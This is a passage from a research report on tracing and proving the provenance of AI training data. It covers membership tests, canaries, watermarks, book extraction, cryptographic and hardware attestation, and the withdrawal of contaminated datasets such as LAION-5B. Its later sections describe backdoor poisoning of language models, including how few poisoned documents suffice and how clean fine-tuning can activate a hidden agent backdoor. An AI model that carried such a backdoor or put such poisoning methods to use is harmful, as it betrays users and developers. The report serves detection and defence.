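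The true positive rate is harder to know, because a model may not memorize a string that appeared once in its training data. If half of the models that trained on the article would rank the string first, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.001 = 500. With a prior probability of 10%, a first-place rank would raise the probability that the model trained on the article to about 98%. But an owner who tests 50 innocent models has about a 5% chance of making at least one false accusation, so the evidence should include the number of models tested.

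Owners can also combine many faint signals. Suppose a publisher creates two random strings for each of 100 articles and tosses a coin to decide which to publish. A model that never trained on the articles should prefer the published string about 50 times. The chance of it doing so at least 65 times is 0.18%. Combining faint signals is also the main advantage of dataset inference, but here the coin tosses ensure that the published and unpublished strings differ only by chance.

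Data buyers could use canaries to detect double selling, which mass balance can't do. A developer could hide random strings in the questions it sends to a vendor that has promised exclusive answers. If a competitor's model later ranked those strings unusually high, the developer would have good reason to believe the material had reached the competitor, but it wouldn't know whether the vendor had sold the material or a thief had copied it.

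Hausenloy and colleagues suggest placing canary strings in particularly dangerous data to detect and prevent its unauthorised use in training. Detection and prevention may need different strings. Developers can exclude marked files only if they know which string to search for, but once a string is public, other pages may quote it and a model can learn it from them. A data owner who wants both could publish one string for developers to search for and keep another secret as evidence of unauthorised training.

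### Watermarked text

A *watermark* spreads a similar random signal through the wording of a text. The owner uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then has a language model write or rewrite the text with a slight preference for green ones. Readers don't notice, but a model trained on enough of this text will also use slightly more green words than expected by chance. The tester needs only samples of the model's writing. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage contained 28 green words when chance would produce about nine. The probability of this happening by chance is about 7 in 100 trillion.

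Zhang and colleagues report that detection can work when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. That share is realistic in fine-tuning, where one vendor may supply much of the data, but most data owners could not reach it in pretraining. The largest models in the 250-document poisoning study were trained on 260 billion tokens, and 5% of that would be 13 billion tokens. Watermarks also suit sellers of synthetic data better than novelists, because adding the watermark means letting a model choose words, which novelists are unlikely to want.

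### Extracting memorised passages

If a model can reproduce a long and unusual passage, the simplest explanation is that it trained on that passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measured how much of 200 books they could recover from 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, repeating this every ten characters through the book.

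The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would get a 50-token continuation right only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of the time. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token, and ordinary prose is rarely that predictable.

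The results varied enormously between books. The table shows how much of two novels the researchers could recover in pieces that each had at least a 1% chance of appearing:

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion parameters | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 0.40% | 0.34% |

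All three models had trained on Books3, which contains both novels, so a test that recovers no text from a book can't rule out that a developer trained on it. Extraction would have given Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim* and was one of the authors who sued Meta, almost no evidence of training that had taken place.

A successful extraction is much more informative than a failed one. Llama 3.1 produced a nearly perfect copy of the entire *Harry Potter* book when given only its first few words. Extraction can work on commercial models too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered four whole books, including *Harry Potter* and *1984*, almost word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both of those books are under copyright in the United States.

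To check for false positives, Cooper and colleagues also tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after those models' training data ended. Only copyright notices and popular quotations reached the threshold. In one of the books, the most likely of about 62,000 original passages had a probability roughly 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. From one Books3 title, it could reproduce only well-known quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

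Zhang and colleagues explain why such false positives are rare. If every plausible continuation is about equally likely, the false positive rate is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. For example, if each of 50 tokens has two plausible options, there are 2⁵⁰ continuations, or about 10¹⁵, so even a million prompts would give a false positive rate of about one in a billion. This reasoning fails for predictable text, such as legal boilerplate, and for prompts that already contain the answer.

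Extraction can establish that words, such as the quotations in Phi 4, were in the training data, but not which copy they came from. A model could have learned a novel from a pirate library, a purchased e-book or thousands of quotations on fan sites. The source matters in disputes like *Bartz*, where the developer's liability depended on how it had obtained the books.

Membership inference and extraction also detect different traces of training. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 training texts that their membership test had correctly identified with the most confidence. Even the easiest text to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A failed extraction therefore doesn't contradict a positive membership test, and using both methods may find more than either alone.

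### The fingerprint audit of August 2026

*Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a fine-tuned model's writing resembles an owner's dataset as a whole. The test is for owners who have not marked their data, can see only the model's answers, and suspect that someone paraphrased the data before training.

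The tester collects about 2,000 answers from the model, starting with blank or very general prompts so that they don't influence the style. A program then compares the answers with about 2,000 of the owner's texts. It gives extra weight to words that are more common in the dataset than in ordinary language, measures how much the two collections overlap in meaning, and reduces the result if their vocabulary differs. In a trial on two medical datasets, the overlap in meaning was 0.762. Dividing this by 1.572 to account for differences in vocabulary gave a score of 0.485.

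Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on each of three datasets and compared each dataset with a similar one from another source. One pair was court rulings from Delaware and Arizona. The test correctly detected use of the owner's data 95.62% of the time and wrongly reported it 4.38% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 22. It still worked when the researchers paraphrased the data or trained a second model to imitate the first. It also worked on a commercial model, GPT-4.1 nano, after they fine-tuned it on 3,000 medical texts.

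The error rates are less reliable than they appear because they come from only three pairs of datasets, which the researchers also used to choose the threshold. Those datasets were also fairly easy to tell apart, since "Delaware" was one of the most distinctive words in the Delaware rulings.

The test also gave positive results when the owner's sample contained none of the texts used in training, only others from the same source. That helps an owner who doesn't know which records were taken, but it means the test detects training on a kind of text rather than on a particular collection. A model trained on Delaware rulings that a competitor lawfully gathered would presumably score much the same as one trained on stolen copies. Huang and colleagues accept that the evidence weakens when two datasets are too similar, or when the owner's data make up only a small part of the training set.

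### What could stand as evidence

Honey testing suggested four requirements for a test of origin: suitable reference samples, a known false positive rate, resistance to cheating, and support from a different kind of evidence. The tests of models differ most on the false positive rate:

| Test | What the tester needs | False positive rate | Use in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Word probabilities | Unknown for commercial models | Further inquiry |
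| Dataset inference | Word probabilities and unpublished texts of the same kind | Unknown, unless a random draw decided what to publish | Further inquiry |
| Random canary | A string placed before release, and word probabilities | At most *k*/*N* | Evidence |
| Watermark | Text marked before release, and the model's answers | Calculable from the random key | Evidence, mainly about fine-tuning |
| Extraction | Word probabilities, or many prompts | Very low for long, unusual passages | Evidence of the text, but not of the copy |
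| Distributional fingerprint | The model's answers | 4.38% on three pairs of datasets | Further inquiry |

Canaries and watermarks also provide suitable reference samples, because the unused strings or keys differ from the chosen one only by chance. Finding such samples is the main difficulty in membership and dataset inference. Extraction depends less on them, but a tester should still try the same method on similar passages that the model can't have seen, as Cooper and colleagues did.

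None of the tests resists cheating completely. Filtering can remove a canary, and paraphrasing weakens any test that depends on exact wording. Duan and colleagues found that even lightly edited training texts were usually classified as unseen. A negative result is therefore poor evidence that a developer did not use the data. Developers may also filter and rephrase web pages for innocent reasons, so removing a canary is not in itself a sign of guilt.

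Even a strong positive result shows only that the material reached the model. The developer may have had a licence, or may have bought the data in good faith from a supplier who lied. Establishing how the developer obtained the material requires contracts, download logs and the developer's records of its training data. A test that justifies only further inquiry can still be valuable if it leads a court or regulator to demand those records.

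Most data owners will test a model only after they become suspicious, when it is too late to mark the data it trained on. Extraction is then the only one of these tests likely to produce strong evidence, and it works best for famous books. A small archive or a vendor of specialist answers would gain more from spending an afternoon adding random strings to its data before the next release.

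## Recording and proving where data came from

Testing a finished model rarely shows how its developer obtained the data. A record made when someone writes or collects the data can show this, if it is accurate and nobody changes it later. Suppliers and developers can build this record in layers. The simplest layer is a hash, or fingerprint, of a file, which takes almost no computation. The most demanding is a mathematical proof that a model resulted from particular data, which still takes too much computation to use for the full training of a large model.

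### Hashes and signatures

A supplier that publishes a dataset's hash in advance has made a *hash commitment*, which lets anyone check later that the file is unchanged. With a modern standard such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. But the check can't establish how the data was produced, so a set of chatbot answers sold as expert work would pass it as long as the file hadn't changed.

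Hashes are more useful if the buyer receives them while the work is going on. A vendor that sends the hashes of its workers' drafts every week can't rewrite those drafts after learning of an audit.

If a dataset has only one hash, nobody can check a single record without having all the others. A *Merkle tree* solves this problem. The supplier hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. To show that a record belongs to the dataset, the supplier reveals the record and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the buyer recomputes the root. A million records need 20 levels, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. At 32 bytes per hash, the evidence for one record takes 640 bytes.

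A hash doesn't show who published it, so the supplier can add a digital signature. It signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A signed statement about data is one kind of *attestation*. Any change to a signed file makes the signature invalid, so signatures would expose the altered dates and results that food fraudsters have put on laboratory certificates. Signatures offer no protection once a thief has the private key. The hackers who published malicious versions of LiteLLM had a maintainer's credentials, and a stolen signing key would be just as useful to an attacker.

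Signing is routine for software but newer for AI. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models, and Nvidia began signing models in its own catalogue. Signed datasets still seem to be rare, although the same technique works for any collection of files.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, has a standard for attaching a signed history to image and video files. The history can record which camera or program made the file and how someone edited it. Some cameras and image generators add these records, but many websites remove them when they process an upload, so a missing record doesn't indicate fraud. The standard also does little for scraped text, since crawlers usually keep only the words.

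### Descriptions in a standard format

A signed manifest is easier to use if every supplier fills in the same fields, because the buyer's software can then find gaps and contradictions. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of companies, wrote the Data Provenance Standards for this purpose. OASIS (2025), a technical standards organisation, announced a committee in March 2025 to build on version 1.0.0, with support from Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Red Hat and others.

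The work is still at an early stage. In *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0*, Bobbitt (2026) asked the committee's eight voting members to approve a draft. Six voted yes, all of whom worked for Cisco, IBM or the data company Blue Street Data. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) gave the public until 12 June to comment. OASIS does not seem to have announced a final version since.

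Developers can also use a bill of materials, which lists the components of a piece of software. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models and datasets. A company that already collects these lists from its software suppliers could extend them to data fairly easily.

Governments have recommended much the same measures. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance on AI data security. It advises organisations to track where data came from, check it against hashes and digitally sign it. The guidance is voluntary, unlike the disclosure laws that apply to some developers.

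### What food blockchains found

Food companies have tried using *blockchains* to keep tamper-proof records across a long supply chain. A blockchain is a shared list in which each new block of entries contains the hash of the block before it. Several companies hold copies, so changing an old entry in one copy breaks all the later hashes and makes that copy differ from the others.

In the best-known trial, Walmart and IBM traced a package of sliced mangoes back to the farm in 2.2 seconds with a blockchain, compared with almost seven days with the existing records. In 2018 Walmart told its suppliers of leafy greens to join the system. Faster tracing helps a retailer withdraw contaminated food, but the trial measured only how quickly Walmart could find the records, not their accuracy.

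A blockchain preserves any false statement entered into it. If the horsemeat traders of 2013 had used one, a trader would have entered horse as beef, and every later buyer would have seen that false entry unaltered. Every method in this section has the same limit, however advanced its mathematics.

It therefore matters who makes the first entry. In 2018 the Food Standards Agency tried using a blockchain to share inspection results in a cattle slaughterhouse. An inspector who has seen the animal and doesn't profit from the sale is a better source than a trader. For commissioned data, the equivalent might be an auditor who watches some of the work and signs the hashes of what the workers wrote that day.

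Shared records also need most of an industry to join. TradeLens, a blockchain for shipping documents that IBM developed with the shipping company Maersk, closed in early 2023 because it had not won enough cooperation across the industry. AI developers, who keep their suppliers secret from one another, may be even harder to persuade. If they did join, a shared list of hashes could reveal that a vendor had sold the same "exclusive" file twice, which separate records can't do. But the vendor could avoid detection by changing a character in each record.

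### Secure hardware

Signed records can show what data a developer received, but not what data it trained on. To show what it trained on, a developer can use a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer whose memory the rest of the machine can't read or alter. The hardware can sign a report about which program ran in that environment.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, built a system of this kind from an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, a graphics processor (GPU) with its own protected mode. For training, it works as follows:

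1. The hardware hashes the protected software, and the GPU confirms that it is in protected mode.
2. The program hashes the starting model, and each record as it reads it.
3. The program trains the model and hashes the result.
4. The hardware signs a report containing these hashes, which an outsider can check against reference values from Intel and Nvidia.

The outsider learns that a particular program turned a particular dataset into a particular model, without seeing the data or the model.

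Large datasets don't fit in protected memory, and the program reads them in random order, so an ordinary hash would vary with that order. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead turned each record into a number and multiplied the numbers together, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime. Multiplication gives the same result in any order.

This takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record, which is little compared with training. Training GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, took 425 minutes instead of 401, an increase of 6%. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 262 minutes instead of 258, an increase of 1.4%. The percentage increase is larger for lighter work such as preparing a dataset, which took 60% longer. These figures exclude any slowdown from the protected mode itself. The prototype also had only one GPU, whereas developers train leading models on many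 thousands.

Some machines don't have a protected GPU. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) says that training a large model entirely on a protected CPU is often impractical. It proposes running the heavy calculations on an ordinary GPU while the protected CPU recomputes a random sample of them.

The hardware can also fail. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which someone extracts secrets by inserting a device between a computer's memory modules and their slots. A full repair requires new hardware. *TEE Anchor* points out that guarded data centres are harder to attack this way, which is reassuring for a customer who rents a machine and fears outsiders, but much less so when the developer owns the data centre and has a motive to cheat. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, so an outsider should give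 more weight to a report from an independent cloud company's machine than to one from the developer's own.

Secure hardware may be most useful for synthetic data, because a computation produces the data. The same prototype can attest that a particular model produced a particular answer to a particular prompt. Attestation made sessions of 50 prompts with the Llama model take about 13% longer. A supplier could use it to prove which model generated each text, which matters for licences and for the risk of subliminal learning. The buyer would still need to examine some prompts, since a supplier could ask the model to repeat text from elsewhere.

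### Proof-of-training-data

A developer without secure hardware could give someone else detailed records of its training to check. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a *proof-of-training-data* as any procedure that convinces a verifier which data produced a model. The procedure should nearly always accept an honest account and reject a false one.

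Repeating the whole training run would be far too expensive, so Choi and colleagues combine cheaper checks:

1. **Fix the order.** The developer hashes every record and combines the hashes into one number, called the seed. The seed determines the model's random starting parameters and the order of the data.
2. **Save the stages.** During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. It later gives the verifier the checkpoints, data and code.
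3. **Test for fresh memories.** The verifier checks whether each checkpoint predicts the data just before it unusually well.
4. **Retrain selected parts.** The verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the declared data, and sees whether it arrives close to the next.

The seed in step 1 is

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

where H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the records, r is a random number that the developer chooses, and ∘ means joining end to end. If the developer changes one character in one record, it gets a different seed and therefore a completely different order. This stops it from training first and then constructing a false dataset that would lead to the same model.

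Step 3 relies on the fact that models remember recent material best. For a record *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the verifier calculates

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen records − loss on d

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. On average, M was highest at the checkpoint immediately after training on the record, and it then slowly declined. A developer that invents checkpoints, or joins two separate training runs together, doesn't reproduce this pattern. Testing 1% of the records costs about 1.3% as much as the original training, without counting any retraining.

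The main experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. Choi and colleagues also found the memory effect in Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters, and it was clearer in the larger ones. Their checks caught every scalable attack published against earlier schemes of this kind. They describe the method as an opening proposal and do not claim that it gives a mathematical guarantee.

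Undeclared data is the hardest to detect, because the verifier can't test whether a model has memorized records that the verifier doesn't have. Checkpoints sometimes provide evidence of it. When the researchers secretly added 5% computer code to the data for one part of the GPT-2 run, the parameters moved noticeably further than usual, and retraining that part confirmed the discrepancy.

Without such a clue, the verifier has to choose parts at random. The GPT-2 run had 18 parts. If *k* of them contain undeclared data and the verifier retrains two, the chance of choosing at least one of the bad parts is

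1 − [(18 − k) / 18] × [(17 − k) / 17]

Retraining two randomly chosen parts of a training run takes 11% of the original computation. The chance that at least one of them is bad is 76% if half of all the parts are bad, but only 11% if one is. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet find copyright violations or backdoors that involve small amounts of data. The 250 documents in the poisoning experiments are far too few for it to detect.

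The method also excludes reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Those attempts don't exist before training begins, so the developer can't commit to them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that proving a dataset was *not* used is a separate open problem. A complete list of hashes could show that a developer didn't train on an exact copy of a book, but it wouldn't reveal a copy with one changed comma, which would have a different hash.

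### Verifiable fine-tuning

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. A checker can do much less work than the person who did the calculation. Suppose a developer says that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. The checker can pick a random column of numbers *r* and test whether

A(Br) = Cr

For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, multiplying A and B the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, but this test takes three million. If the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a prime *p*, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/*p*. The proofs used for AI extend this idea and also hide the tables.

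Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, apply such proofs to fine-tuning in five stages:

1. **Commit.** The developer puts every example into a Merkle tree, along with its stated source and licence. It also publishes hashes of the starting model and of the training rules.
2. **Sample.** It draws examples either from a public seed, so that anyone can repeat the choice, or secretly, with a proof that they belong to the committed dataset.
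3. **Prove.** For each training step, it proves that the change to the model follows from those examples and rules, within stated rounding errors.
4. **Combine.** It merges the proofs of all the steps into one.
5. **Verify.** An outsider checks the combined proof against the published hashes.

To keep the cost down, the developer uses *LoRA*, which trains only a small addition to the model. LoRA leaves a large table of parameters W unchanged and adds the product of two narrow tables, B and A, giving W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a width, or *rank*, of 8, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W.

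Each step took 16.8 seconds to prove at rank 8 with texts of 2,048 tokens, and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. Proving 10,000 steps one after another at rank 8 would take about 47 hours. Merging 10,000 proofs took under nine minutes on four GPUs. The final proof was about 4 megabytes and took less than 0.2 seconds to check. The rounding raised perplexity by 2% to 3%, making the model slightly worse at predicting text.

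The scheme can also enforce quotas. Akgül and colleagues simulated a rule capping medical examples at 5% of each pass through the data, and the developer could prove compliance without showing the examples. But the proof is based on labels, so if a vendor marks a medical record as general, or a pirated text as licensed, the developer can commit to the false label and still produce a valid proof.

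### The largest model with a training proof

Akgül and colleagues do not report the size of their model, as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) note in their survey, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, so their times are hard to compare with others. OPT-13B, with 13 billion parameters, seems to be the largest model for which anyone had shown a cryptographic proof of training by late 2026. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved one step of its LoRA fine-tuning on a single example. On one GPU, the proof took 249 seconds, and committing to the numbers involved took another 554. Checking the proof took under four seconds.

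That is still far from proving a whole training run. At 249 seconds a step, 10,000 steps would take 29 days to prove, plus another 64 days if each step needed the full 554 seconds of new commitments. The proof also covers only the small addition, not the data that produced the other 13 billion parameters. Published proofs of training a complete neural network have reached only tens of millions of parameters. One of them, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes to prove each step for a model with 10 million.

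According to Xia and colleagues, proving a training step for LoRA models of 3 to 13 billion parameters takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. At that rate, a one-month pretraining run would take about 83 years to prove on the same hardware. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) cites proofs that took 518 to 4,200 times as long as the training even for logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model.

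The proofs are slow partly because AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proofs use numbers of about 256 bits. The developer must also account for every intermediate value. For one LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model, these values took up 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The job fits on a single GPU only because the program handles one layer of the model at a time. Better chips and methods will probably speed up the proofs, but a 1,000-fold slowdown is a lot to overcome.

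Some newer proofs cover larger models but do not show how those models were trained. Xia and colleagues list a company's proof that a model with 31 billion parameters produced a given output. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, report proofs for models of up to 13 billion parameters. The developer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. The estimate of 131 seconds for the largest model is the sum of separately measured operation times.

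Liang and colleagues warn against treating such a certificate as a broader guarantee of provenance. It could still help with tests that need word probabilities from a finished model. A data owner could ask the developer to prove the model's scores on a canary and on the unused random strings without revealing its parameters.

### Suppliers' objections

Suppliers have good reasons not to hand over complete records. A buyer that learns the names of a vendor's experts could hire them directly, and one that learns a broker's sources could buy from them without the broker. Records of people's work also contain private information, and the Mercor breach showed that thieves want it. Developers have the same concern about disclosing their own training data, and Choi and colleagues' method requires them to show the verifier that data along with their model and code.

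Hashes offer partial proof of where data came from. A supplier can give the buyer only the root of a Merkle tree and later reveal the few records that an auditor picks. The supplier should add a secret random number to each record before hashing it, because otherwise someone who suspects that a short record contains a certain name could hash that name and look for a match.

Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs can keep more of the data hidden. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its dataset and model, proves that the model was trained on that dataset, and then answers auditors' questions with further proofs. In principle, an auditor could learn how many records carry a certain licence without reading any of them. But the cost figures Liang and colleagues cite for ZkAudit are for a model with only 3.5 million parameters. Choi and colleagues suggest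 a simpler arrangement, an isolated computer cluster that the developer and the verifier both trust, where the verifier can run checks without taking anything away.

None of these methods lets an auditor judge whether a hidden record is true. To find out, somebody has to read a few drafts, speak to a few workers or call a few rightsholders. Confidentiality is therefore a strong reason not to give competitors or the public a full list of sources, but a weak reason to stop an independent auditor from inspecting a small random sample.

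### What developers could require now

The layers differ enormously in cost and maturity:

| Layer | Cost | Maturity in late 2026 | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Almost nothing | Routine | The file is unchanged since someone hashed it | Who made it, or whether its label is true |
| Signature | Low, but someone must protect the key | Routine for software, newer for models, rare for datasets | The holder of a key made the statement | That the statement is true |
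| Standard description | Staff time | OASIS draft of May 2026 | Nothing by itself, but makes claims easy to compare | That the entries are true |
| Secure hardware | 1.4% to 6% more training time, beyond the cost of protected mode | Prototype on one GPU, up to 8 billion parameters | Which program trained which model on which data | The data's origin, or anything if someone has tampered with the hardware |
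| Proof-of-training-data | 1.3% of training, plus retraining | Research, up to 1 billion parameters | Strong evidence that most of the declared data was used | The absence of small additions |
| Cryptographic training proof | About 1,000 times the training step | Research, single LoRA steps up to 13 billion parameters | The change to the model follows from the committed data | The data's origin or permissions |

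A developer could require the top three layers from every paid supplier today. This means a signed manifest with standard fields and a hash for each file. The OASIS draft is a reasonable starting point for the fields, even if they later change. Free software can do the hashing and signing, so a small supplier's main work is filling in the manifest.

The contract should require suppliers to create these records as the work happens and hold them liable for false entries. Signatures are then useful because a supplier can't easily deny making an entry it signed.

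Asking for secure hardware would be reasonable only in special cases, such as when a supplier provides synthetic data or a contractor fine-tunes a model on sensitive records. Cryptographic training proofs are too slow to require of anyone. A developer with money to spend on provenance would do better to pay someone to check a sample of the first entries in the record, since all the later layers depend on them.

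## Withdrawing contaminated data and repairing models

Good records of where data came from are most valuable when someone discovers contamination after training. The developer then has to work out which datasets and models contain the bad material, warn everyone who holds a copy, and decide whether it can repair the models. Food companies have long experience with tracing and warning, but they rarely try to repair a contaminated product because they can destroy it and make another.

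### How a food recall works

A food company gives each batch a number and records its ingredients and the customers who received it. If the company finds a fault, it identifies the affected batches, tells the authorities and the businesses that bought them, and takes the products off sale. *Food safety and animal feed incidents*, a guide for Northern Irish businesses, calls this a *withdrawal* if the food hasn't reached consumers. In a *recall*, the company also tells consumers what to do, such as throw the food away. The Food Standards Agency's *Guidance on Food Traceability, Withdrawals and Recalls within the UK Food Industry* includes templates for a contact list, a decision log and notices, so a company can prepare them in advance.

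The first estimate of what to recall is often too small. *Incidents & Resilience Annual Report 2025/26* (Johnson and Whitby, 2026) describes how a manufacturer recalled infant formula across the EU in December 2025 because it might contain cereulide, a bacterial toxin. Officials said products sent to the UK were unaffected, but in January further tests on samples the manufacturer had kept showed otherwise. Investigators traced the toxin to an oil in the formula and suspected one supplier in China. More batches were recalled, then a second manufacturer's products, and the recalls eventually affected 99 countries and territories. The usefulness of the kept samples is another reason for a data buyer to keep old deliveries.

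Two other cases show how much recalls depend on records. Inspectors investigating eggshell supplements linked to salmonella couldn't establish where the product had gone because the British seller's records were so poor. The seller had also put far more on the market than the inspectors first thought. A supplier of cattle feed suspected of causing botulism could identify the batch and tell its customers to stop using it, and investigators confirmed that every recipient knew. Good records limited the harm, but more than 700 cattle still died.

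### The LAION-5B withdrawal

LAION-5B is a list of more than 5.8 billion web addresses of images, with captions, published by the non-profit organisation LAION. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December, Thiel (2023) reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the dataset linked to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He had compared the images with fingerprints of known material and searched for similar ones. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances, 1,008 of which outside experts had validated.

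LAION took the dataset down on 19 December. LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from a journalist only a day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. The complaint seems fair, since a maintainer that hears early can prepare to withdraw a dataset before publicity draws attention to the material.

To find the bad links, LAION obtained 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and web addresses from child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada, and more hashes from Thiel. It compared them with hashes of its own images, which it had computed in March 2023 to guard against poisoning, in response to the research on expired domains by Carlini and colleagues. Comparing hashes let LAION find illegal images without opening them. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had validated.

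LAION calls its count of 2,236 links an upper bound because many of them were probably dead. But the bound covers only material that the lists contained and the hashes could match. Of the 3,114 hashes that Thiel supplied, 1,714 matched. Exact hashes miss resized images, which may explain some of the unmatched hashes. As a further precaution, LAION removed about 65 million entries that an image classifier had rated as very probably unsafe and whose text looked suspicious.

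LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. Anyone with an old copy can delete the entries that are missing from the new version. Publishing a list of only the bad links instead would have led people to images of abuse. Because LAION also removed millions of harmless entries, comparing the two versions doesn't show which links were illegal.

LAION couldn't force users to make this comparison, because each held a separate copy of the pictures. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that it is hard to clean a dataset, or stop its distribution, when no central authority hosts the data. As with Books3, withdrawing the official version left other people's copies and models in place.

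### What happened to the models

Thiel also wanted websites to stop offering models trained on the material. The main concern was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator with few safeguards. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that the company Runway removed the model from Hugging Face the day before LAION released the cleaned dataset. Runway described this as a planned retirement of models it no longer maintained.

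By then the model had spread too widely to recall. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reported more than 6 million downloads from Hugging Face in the preceding month. Another website, Civitai, still offered the model and hundreds of versions derived from it. Users later put copies back on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* points to one of these copies and describes its hash as identical to that of Runway's original. A case study by the child-safety group Thorn, published by Partnership on AI in November 2024, found that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular way to generate abuse images in dark web communities.

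Thorn attributes the risk partly to the abuse images in the training data and partly to the combination of adult sexual images with innocent pictures of children. Deleting the illegal images and retraining would therefore have removed only one cause. One of LAION's two new versions also leaves out most sexual content, which addresses the other.

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can respond much more easily. It can switch every customer to an older version within minutes, which gives it time to attempt a repair.

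### Retraining and restarting

The most thorough repair is to delete the bad data and train again from scratch. It is also the most expensive, and it works only if the developer has found enough of the bad data. Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that any poison left in the dataset can put the backdoor into the new model. Suppose an attacker planted 500 documents of the kind that Souly and colleagues tested, and the developer finds 240. The remaining 260 are probably enough to recreate the backdoor. It is safer to remove everything from the same source, including documents that passed the checks, because the checks may have missed some of the poison.

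A developer that saved checkpoints during training can restart from the last one saved before the bad data. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, tested this on existing models that he had trained further. During the original run, he logged the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates, which set the size of each training step. He then replayed the run with the unwanted examples blanked out. In one model, all 2.8 billion parameters matched those from a separate run without the unwanted examples.

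The method saves little if the bad examples are scattered. If *m* of them appear at random points in one pass through the data, they divide the run into *m* + 1 stretches of equal average length. The developer can keep only the first stretch, so the expected share it must repeat is

1 − 1 / (m + 1) = m / (m + 1)

If bad examples are scattered at random through a training run, retraining from just before the first one means repeating, on average, 50% of the run for one bad example, 95.2% for 20 and 99.6% for 250. Removing a random 5% of the training examples from the largest model took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. When the bad examples all came late in a smaller model's run, Abdullah X had to repeat only 40.8% of the steps.

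Restarting is most useful for commissioned data, which often enters during fine-tuning, because the developer can return to the pretrained model and repeat only the final stages, which take less compute. In the experiments, the log for the largest model took up only 4 megabytes, while one checkpoint took up 11 gigabytes. However, the experiments used a single GPU, and nobody can recreate the logs for a model trained without them.

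### Further training on clean data

Continuing to train on clean data is simpler, but its effect on backdoors is unpredictable. In the language-switching experiment by Souly and colleagues, one backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. A developer therefore can't predict from the early decline when a backdoor will be gone.

Training on clean data can make a hidden backdoor usable. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned models rarely ran the attacker's command straight after pretraining, because they hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Clean fine-tuning taught them the format, and the largest model's backdoor was then already about as effective as it would be at the end of post-training. A developer that tests only the pretrained model could therefore miss the backdoor.

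### Machine unlearning

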